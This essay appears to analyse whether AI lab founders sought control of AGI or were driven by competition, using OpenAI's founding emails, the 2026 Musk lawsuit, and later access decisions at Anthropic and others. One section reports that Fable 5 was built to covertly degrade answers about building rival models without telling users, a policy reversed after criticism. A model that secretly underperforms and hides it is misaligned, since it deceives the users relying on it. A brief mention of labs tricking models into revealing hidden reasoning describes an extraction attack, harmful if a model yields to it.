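The founders' expectations may also have changed since they started. Seven-week leads, open-weight models close behind and White House delays to releases are all recent, and a founder could have given up hope of controlling AGI after seeing them. DeepMind and OpenAI began years before there was any lead to measure, so the 2026 rankings are poor evidence of why their founders started.

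## Why the leading laboratories were founded

The emails that OpenAI's founders sent one another between 2015 and 2018 are much better evidence of what they wanted. Most became public after Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, either as court exhibits or because OpenAI published them to defend itself. The founders wrote them before OpenAI had anything to sell, and argued in them at length about who should control AGI.

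### "Someone other than Google"

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk about starting an AI project. He thought that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

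Taken literally, this is a denial motive aimed only at Google. A month later, though, Altman emailed Musk to propose a board of five: the two of them, Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and the five would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman also wrote that the AI should empower individuals and that a distributed future seemed safest, so he probably wasn't planning for five people to run the world. Musk agreed to all of it. Any nonprofit needs a board, but this one would have left the hardest questions about AGI to the two men behind the project and three technology billionaires.

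Musk's fear of Google was more personal. He testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that Larry Page had shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity. Much of his worry was about Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind Google had bought in 2014. Greg Brockman, a cofounder of OpenAI and now its president, attended a dinner about AI with Musk and Altman. The first thing he remembered Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*.

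In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no example of Hassabis expressing such a philosophy, so the email is good evidence of Musk's fears but not of DeepMind's plans.

Competition affected OpenAI from its first day. On the morning of its announcement in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Brockman told Musk that Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. Musk answered that OpenAI should pay whatever it took, or DeepMind would beat it. The founders faced this pressure because they had chosen to set up a rival to Google.

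### The cost of competing

By 2017, the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. The sums they discussed grew quickly:

| Date | Sum |
|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk wants to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending |
| July 2017 | Sutskever asks for up to $18 million over the next year for more chips, and thinks AGI will need less than $10 billion of hardware |
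| November 2017 | Brockman expects to need at most $150 million for 2018 |
| December 2018 | Musk says several hundred million dollars won't be enough and OpenAI needs billions every year |
| 2019–2023 | Microsoft invests $13 billion |

Musk gave about $38 million. Later investment suggests that the founders were right that they needed far more money than donors had provided, and if anything they underestimated how much.

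However, how much they needed depended on their goals. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, another of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. His list of what OpenAI had to do to be "in the business of building safe AGI" began with having the best AI results each year. A laboratory that only wanted to study the safety of other people's systems could have managed with much less. Sutskever added that with enough funding, OpenAI would have a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". That is at least a mild wish for control, although he didn't say any one person should have it.

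Later that month, Musk sent his cofounders an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI. He expected China to do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and said this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit through 2017, become a for-profit that also made hardware in 2018, and eventually become a government project. The last stage suggests that he did not want to keep AGI for himself, although he wrote only question marks for its date.

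### Who would have the final say

In August 2017, OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Elon Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step, and the founders began negotiating over a new company.

On August 28, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, summarized Brockman and Sutskever's position for Musk. They would accept his having near-full control for the first two or three years if he spent enough time on the company, but they insisted on an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to go start a company.

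Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. He testified that he was the largest backer and thought his stake should reflect that, Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. OpenAI says he demanded this stake, but his cofounders were willing to consider it. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had proposed giving Musk a bare majority and themselves 11% each, according to Local News Matters.

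Control of the board was a separate matter. On September 13, Musk proposed that he should have the right to appoint four directors, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would "change quickly" as investors and independent directors joined. Adding or removing a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. If his four appointees voted together, the proposal would have worked like this:

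| Directors | Musk's seats | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

With 16 directors, the four founders would together have 7 votes, or 44%. Musk said 25% was the least influence he would be comfortable having himself. He also wrote that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was against them, "we should probably lose". Someone determined to have control would not normally propose a board that could outvote him.

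But Musk could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Adding an eighth director would have ended his majority, and it would have needed six of the seven votes, including at least three of his four. Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a deadline for giving up control, but the plan had none. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect.

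Musk also wanted to be chief executive, although he told his cofounders that he hated the job. On September 15, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, and a deal seemed close.

### The letter of September 20

Five days later, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a joint email titled "Honest Thoughts". They had been about to make their final commitment but had realized the day before that it was a mistake. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that absolute control was extremely important to him. As an example, they said he had insisted on a job he disliked so that everyone would know who was in charge.

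Musk had apparently argued that they could leave if they disagreed with him. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual, so the threat of leaving would no longer restrain him. This is the letter's most important argument, because it explains why control of a company could become control of AGI. It holds even if Musk was not unusually ambitious. They also pointed out that OpenAI existed partly to stop Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship", so it would make no sense to build a structure that would let Musk create one.

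Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that he had been right to resist Musk on the long-term question, which they had been ready to ignore. But they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because they didn't understand why he, too, cared so much about being chief executive, and his reasons kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Zilis later reported that Altman had lost a lot of trust in them and wanted ten days away to think.

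Sutskever and Brockman also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they hadn't objected to Musk's control because their own shares seemed good enough. This is easy to believe because admitting it didn't help them with either reader. The two people most worried about an AGI dictatorship nearly agreed, partly for money, to a structure that allowed one. A developer could therefore put someone in control of AGI without anyone in the negotiation having planned it.

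The letter was part of a negotiation, so its writers could have exaggerated their fears or their generosity. They wanted Musk's money and help, and to keep working with him they offered to give up their shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. Musk, however, didn't dispute their description of his motives when he replied. He wrote that he'd had enough, that discussions were over, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

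### From the failed deal to Musk's departure

In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his private journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He also wrote of Musk that "we want him out", but called taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him "morally bankrupt".

Musk's lawyers quoted several of these lines as proof of deceit. OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), including an ordered list of options. The first choice was a for-profit with an "appropriate control structure", the second a well-funded nonprofit, and the third for Brockman and Sutskever to quit and do their own thing. The journal does show that the disagreement was also about Brockman and Sutskever wanting a for-profit that they would run without Musk, and not purely about protecting humanity from a dictator.

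Musk hadn't given up on controlling OpenAI either. Techyes (2026) reports that he apparently suggested putting Zilis and two other aides on its board, which would have given him control of the nonprofit. A nonprofit has no shares, so he can't have been protecting an investment, though a large donor might reasonably want to protect his donations. Around the same time, he was considering setting up an AI laboratory inside Tesla, his car company, and giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board.

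By January 31, 2018, Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with one of the clearest statements against racing by any founder. He wrote that OpenAI should work harder on safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that it should make clear it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

In the same email, Brockman proposed a massive data center, custom chips and a staff of 900 by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He may not have seen any conflict, because a company that is far ahead can avoid a close finish, and he believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. But a rival that saw only the data center and the hiring would have had good reason to speed up.

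Musk agreed with Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and use its revenue. Even with that revenue, Musk thought OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. OpenAI's team refused, and he left the board in February. Zilis urged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down, calling it the only "nonnegotiable net good action" she could see. He doubted he could do much. Her plea clearly shows a denial motive, because slowing Hassabis would not by itself have put Musk in charge of anything.

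In December 2018, Musk told his former cofounders that without dramatic changes, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google. He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis". OpenAI blacked out that name when it published the email, but it is visible in the copy on Tech Emails, an archive of court exhibits.

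According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that Musk left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI, and these emails mostly support that account. The testimony was meant to make Musk look less principled, but it also weakens the case that he cared only about control. Musk kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, two years after he had lost any formal say in its decisions. But the project he preferred was at Tesla, where he was already chief executive.

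To raise money, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Microsoft then invested billions without getting the post of chief executive in return. The need for capital therefore explains the founders' wish for a for-profit company much better than it explains Musk's terms. In 2017, however, nobody in the negotiation could be sure that an investor would ever offer so much money for so little control.

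### What the trial added

The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman said Musk had wanted to control the company and profit from it. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the founders thought no single person should control AGI. He also said that when his cofounders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

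Altman called Musk's remark a "hair-raising" moment. It suggests that Musk hadn't thought seriously about giving up control, but Altman was recalling it nine years later, when Musk was suing him. By Altman's account, Musk also said that he hadn't thought about the question much. OpenAI adds that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he needed full control of the new company because not having it had hurt him in the past. These are reasons to want a valuable company and control of it, but neither is specifically about AGI.

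Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty in turn. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury heard about a 2023 memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and that former board member Helen Toner testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight. If Toner is right, Altman disliked having someone above him at least as much as Musk did. This makes his testimony about everyone else's wish for control less persuasive, though it doesn't show what he wanted in 2015.

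Several witnesses also had a lot to lose. Brockman said he owned about $30 billion of OpenAI shares, and Sutskever put his stake at about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman has said he holds no direct stake. Musk owned a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

On May 18, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year limit, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), and it had no reason to decide what any founder had wanted. *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Musk's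 lawyer promised an appeal.

Both sides quoted the exhibits selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic, but in the full notes of the call, he was asking how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would be essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's 2024 account starts in November 2015 with Musk suggesting an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit, but in another email that month he suggested an independent nonprofit that would distribute strong AI widely, according to The Verge. Because it starts in November, the account also leaves out Altman's earlier plan for a board of five.

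The founders did not write down some of their most sensitive discussions. In December 2018, Altman offered to tell Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he would rather not put either in an email. The surviving messages show that the founders feared Google, fought over control and needed money, but we can't tell how much each of these mattered because we don't know what the founders said on the phone.

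OpenAI's founders had more than one motive. Musk worried about falling behind during the same months that he was negotiating for majority ownership. Brockman and Sutskever rejected one-person control, but they wanted to build AGI themselves and had hoped to profit from it. Fear of Google came first and was the reason for starting OpenAI. The struggle over control became serious when the founders thought they might succeed.

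### How the other founders explained themselves

Outsiders have far less private correspondence from the founders of the other laboratories, so most of the evidence about them is public statements.

DeepMind's mission, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, was an enormous scientific ambition. Its founders sold it to Google four years after founding it, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. People whose main aim was to control AGI would presumably have been reluctant to sell, though they may have had no other way to pay for the research. The sale did not reassure Musk, who now saw Hassabis's ability combined with Google's money.

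Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. When it launched in 2021, the company described large AI systems as useful but unpredictable, unreliable and opaque, and said it wanted to make progress on those problems. This explains the founders' interest in safety research better than their need for a new company. Anthropic's later bet on having careful developers at the frontier resembles Altman's case for "someone other than Google" in his email of May 2015, except that Anthropic's criterion is safety.

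Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and announced that July that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Also that March, he signed an open letter calling for every laboratory to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He may have acted out of sincere fear of what OpenAI and Google were doing, but xAI had no such model to pause, and the delay would have given it time to catch up. He had also seen OpenAI succeed without him, and in October 2022 he had complained to Altman that its $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch".

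After years at OpenAI, where he saw how hard it was to agree on who should be in charge, Sutskever still chose to cofound another private company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. The company had "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, and said its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

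## Decisions about what rivals may have

The head of a laboratory has to decide who else may use its chips, research and models. These decisions can be better evidence of motive than a mission statement, because the laboratory or its rivals lose something by them. Each can be made for safety, for commercial reasons or to deny rivals the technology.

### Foreclosure

Foreclosure is an act that is profitable mainly because it weakens a competitor. Suppose an ice cream maker lends a shop a freezer on condition that the shop puts no other brand in it. The freezer costs the maker $1,000 a year. If it would bring in $1,200 a year before that cost, even with other brands on sale in the shop, the loan is worthwhile anyway. But if it would bring in only $700, plus another $500 from customers who can't find the brand they wanted, the maker gains only because the condition keeps rivals out.

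An ice cream maker that supplies a shop with a freezer may require the shop to stock only the maker's ice cream in it. This leaves no room for a new brand, whatever the maker's motive. The condition is also quite normal, because the maker paid for the freezer and doesn't want to chill a rival's ice cream for free. Companies routinely sign exclusive contracts, keep research secret and undercut newcomers, usually to make money. Evidence that a developer shut out rivals therefore shows that it wanted weaker competitors, but not why.

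### Exclusive access to chips

Sutskever's July 2017 list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included an instruction to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". In the email, which OpenAI published, he mentioned two possible sources of chips. One was a four-chip card that someone thought he could build in two years. Enough of these would have put OpenAI almost level with Google. The other was a design by the startup Cerebras, which Sutskever considered far better. If the Cerebras chips were real, he wrote, exclusive access to them would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

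OpenAI had a strong competitive reason to want better chips. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before to compete. But to catch up with Google, OpenAI only needed access to the chips, not exclusive rights to them. Exclusivity would also have kept the chips from Facebook, universities and everyone else, so a wish to keep them from Google doesn't explain it well.

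Sutskever gave no safety reason for exclusivity either, though he may have thought that a large lead would give OpenAI time to be careful. Exclusivity also had a more ordinary explanation. Brockman and Musk discussed a merger with Cerebras the next day, and a company that merges with a chipmaker would expect first claim on its chips. In September, Sutskever and Brockman were still considering a purchase, but they worried that Musk would buy Cerebras through Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

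No merger followed, so the email is evidence of what Sutskever wanted, not of anything OpenAI did to its rivals. He wanted OpenAI to be far ahead of everyone, which fear of Google alone doesn't explain. But he didn't want any one person to control the result, as he made clear when the founders fought over who would run the company.

### Sharing less as AGI approached

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever sent his cofounders his thoughts on an essay that criticized sharing all AI research. The essay warned that if AI suddenly becomes very powerful, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

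Sutskever agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, but its summary cut Sutskever's sentence off after "science". VentureBeat gives the rest, in which he called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

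Safety is the best supported explanation for why OpenAI considered secrecy in 2016, although critics of closed AI companies usually suspect that safety is an excuse and the real motive is money. In this exchange, the argument for secrecy was about safety, while Sutskever gave a practical business reason for openness. OpenAI had no product sales to protect through secrecy. In November 2015, Altman had also proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

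That doesn't establish why OpenAI later kept its models closed. Once it had customers, secrecy also protected its income, so the policy could have continued for that reason instead. The founders also seem to have assumed that the unscrupulous person would not be one of them.

Musk complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*). At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his "Yup" and whether xAI had made its own advanced versions of Grok open source. Musk answered, "No, but it will," according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. xAI thus kept its best models closed while it was trying to catch up, which suggests that competition affected Musk's policy on openness at least as much as principle did.

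### A free model to discourage newcomers

A developer can also weaken rivals by giving something away. On October 1, 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI, a startup known for publishing its models, or someone else did. He wrote that a release would help discourage others from releasing equally powerful models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded" (transcribed from the trial evidence in Willison, 2026).

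Suppose a new company needs $50 million to train such a model, and investors see a 20% chance that the company will be worth $400 million and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is $80 million, so they invest. If OpenAI gives away an equally good model, the chance of success might fall to 10%. The company's expected value is then only $40 million, so they don't invest. OpenAI would have lost little by doing this, because it had already shown its board GPT-4, a much better model it could sell.

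OpenAI's other leaders discussed Stability in similar terms that year. In messages from the unsealed evidence, quoted in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), Sutskever worried that OpenAI was treating open source as a side show and not going far enough to "really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another senior leader, wanted to bring OpenAI's technology to as many developers as possible, which she thought would help the company keep its lead and reduce competition in the long term. But she objected to rushing out a model within a couple of weeks in response to Stability's upcoming release of a similar one, calling this "not in line at all with my motivations".

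They also considered cutting off rivals' funding more directly. Reid Hoffman, an early supporter of OpenAI, had cofounded a competitor, Inflection, and Sutskever felt betrayed. In October 2022, Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to fund competitors. Brockman planned to ask Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, whether he would buy shares on that condition. A company has a normal reason to want this promise, because an investor who learns its plans could pass them on to a rival. But the promise would also make it harder for rivals to raise money, even if the investor kept those plans secret.

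Altman listed the effect on new companies as an advantage of the release, which is good evidence that he was considering foreclosure. A wish to keep others from releasing dangerous models is a much less plausible motive, because releasing an equally powerful model first would put the same abilities in everyone's hands. A denial motive doesn't fit well either, because "new efforts" could mean anyone. It is unclear from the messages whether Altman wanted fewer competitors for profit or to have more say over AGI.

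In February 2023, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had ensured that "neither google nor anyone else" was on a path to unilateral control over AGI. This is hard to reconcile with his email of four months earlier, because if new developers can't raise money, fewer companies remain to stop any one of them from gaining control. Altman may have thought that OpenAI alone was enough of a counterweight to Google, but then preventing unilateral control depended on OpenAI's own restraint.

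### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic went the other way in April 2026, when it kept a finished model from the public. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, and access to it and its successors changed several times in three months:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected organizations in a program called Project Glasswing |
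| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model | Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, but only a few partners could use Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department bars foreigners from both | Nobody, because Anthropic disabled them for all customers |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access after the government lifts its order | The public and selected partners again |

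Anthropic said it withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the model's large increase in capabilities. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools.

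Some skeptics suspected a publicity stunt. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes one who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". A company benefits when people believe its product is too powerful to sell.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI examined the public evidence and distinguished between finding a software flaw and exploiting it. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one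 Anthropic gave its partners.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they were searching harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. Britain's AI Security Institute also found an improvement over earlier models in its own tests, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

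The safety explanation is credible. A lead of several months would not keep such abilities from attackers for long, but it was enough to help defenders, and Anthropic released a version with safeguards after two months. A wish to keep the model from rivals does not explain the decision well. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the partners. A developer with that aim would be unlikely to have given the model to Google, though OpenAI is not on the list.

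Whatever Anthropic's reason for waiting, its own staff could still use a better model than the public could buy, which is the kind of advantage that worries Cotra. Waiting also cost Anthropic sales, since it later charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its previous best public models, although some of the publicity may have made up for that.

Fears about cyberattacks also prompted the government's June order, but this order restricted access by nationality. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to keep foreigners from using the models. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable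 models* reported that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic added more safeguards, so it evidently did not intend them to be permanent.

### Refusing to help build rival models

Fable 5's general release in June included a restriction aimed at other AI developers. The model passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. But if someone asked for help developing a frontier language model, Fable 5 would give a worse answer without telling the user. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's request or adjusting the model itself.

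Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model, disclosed the planned restriction and explained that the company was worried about "accelerating other AI developers" that might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected the worst rivals to ignore them. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a large model, and Anthropic expected it not to affect the vast majority of AI research.

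In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this a market entrenchment tactic. His best evidence was that Anthropic hid this restriction but told users about the one on biology, where a mistake could be far deadlier. Hiding a restriction makes it harder to evade, but that is also true of biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared the secrecy would ruin academic tests of the model and make it hard to trust anything Anthropic released.

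Anthropic backed down the day after the release and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). It began sending these requests openly to Opus 4.8. This addressed Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but competitors still couldn't use Anthropic's best public model to build their own models.

Such a restriction makes commercial sense, because few companies want to sell a tool that helps customers build its replacement. There is also a plausible safety reason, since AI that speeds up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But Anthropic kept using the unrestricted model in its own work. The restriction also depended on what a user asked for, not on how careful the user's employer was. It would have been more convincing as a safety measure if developers with safeguards as good as Anthropic's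 could have applied for an exemption.

Of Anthropic's decisions, this one best fits a wish for control, because it held back every rival and left Anthropic free to continue. But a company that distrusted every rival, or only wanted to protect its sales, would have done the same. The test about costly acts, one of the five for telling control from competition, doesn't help much here, because Anthropic gave up only sales that would have strengthened its competitors.

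### Keeping advanced AI from China

Anthropic is much more open about its wish to hold back China. On July 27, 2026, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that his main concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He renewed his 2024 call for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and asked for a crackdown on smuggling. He argued that China can't make enough of its own chips to overtake American developers.

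Amodei's motive for supporting chip controls is clearly to deny China the technology, because the controls would not stop OpenAI or Google from building it. The policy also helps Anthropic commercially by weakening its cheapest competitors, and Anthropic loses no chip sales. Amodei's support is therefore weak evidence of how much he would sacrifice to hold China back.

Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models with public weights. Amodei opposed the ban, even though it would have removed low-cost competition for Anthropic. He argued that it would do nothing about a model that China trained in secret for its army, and that terrorists and hackers would ignore it. He acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

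Amodei thus declined to support a ban that would have worked mainly by weakening competitors. But supporting it would have been awkward, because people were already accusing Anthropic of wanting it and most of the industry had just opposed restricting open models. The measures he did support would also weaken the Chinese companies.

### Training on a rival's answers

One of those measures was a campaign against distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes much less computing power than reaching the same ability from scratch. Amodei argued that it lets Chinese developers partly evade the chip controls and come within a few months of the best American models.

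Developers also have a commercial reason to object to rivals copying their models' answers. Suppose one company spends $5 billion developing a model, and another gets nearly the same result for $500 million by copying its answers. With the same number of customers, the second company can charge a tenth as much and still recover its development costs. If this happens often enough, nobody will want to pay the $5 billion.

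Critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. They also consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Lambert thinks Anthropic has published too little to make its accusations fully believable. He suspects that Chinese laboratories trick the models into revealing their hidden reasoning, which is especially useful for training. He thinks Anthropic probably can't prevent this completely without making its product worse.

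Anthropic's Fable 5 sends suspected distillation requests to a weaker model no matter who makes them, as any company protecting its product would want. Anthropic's public lobbying, however, is mostly about China, which fits a motive of keeping the technology from a rival. The commercial motive and the motive to deny China the technology reinforce each other, and Anthropic has not had to choose between them.

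### The case for open weights

An open letter dated July 24, 2026, defended both distillation and models with public weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the letter's signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that they were responding to possible government restrictions after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models. Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign.

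Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models prevent a few companies from keeping the gains of AI for themselves. A customer can run such a model on its own computers, adapt it and keep its data private, and no supplier can take it away. The paper adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the ones attackers use. It acknowledges that nobody can recall a model after its release, and that changes people make to it are hard to trace. On distillation, it calls for laws aimed at unlawful copying, without sweeping restrictions on the technique.

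Amodei agrees with much of this, including the benefits for competition and the need for targeted rules on distillation. He mainly objects that equal access doesn't always help defenders as much as attackers. If a model helped someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, vaccines and other defenses could still take years. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favor large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

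Many signatories have commercial reasons for their position too. Nvidia, whose chief executive led the effort according to Axios, sells chips to companies that run open models. OpenAI and Google signed even though both depend on selling access to closed models. OpenAI praised open models for increasing competition, less than four years after Altman proposed using one to make it harder for competitors to raise money. Both effects are possible, because a free model helps companies that build on it and hurts companies hoping to sell something similar.

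## Safety commitments when rivals are close

A developer can often hold back its rivals at little expense, but holding itself back takes time and money, so its own safety commitments are a better test of how strongly competition influences it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety pledge, partly because of competition. In the same month, it refused the Pentagon's terms and lost the work to OpenAI. Later that year, OpenAI twice stopped training its best models while its rivals carried on.

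### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. When a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it fell behind on safeguards, the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". The 2024 version kept the commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

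Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed this pledge:

| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic doesn't train or deploy the model | Anthropic weighs the risks against the benefits and may continue |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for each level of ability, with the highest levels largely undefined | Plans for Anthropic itself, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
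| Conduct of rivals | Mostly irrelevant | Can oblige Anthropic to delay or help justify continuing |
| Public reports | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

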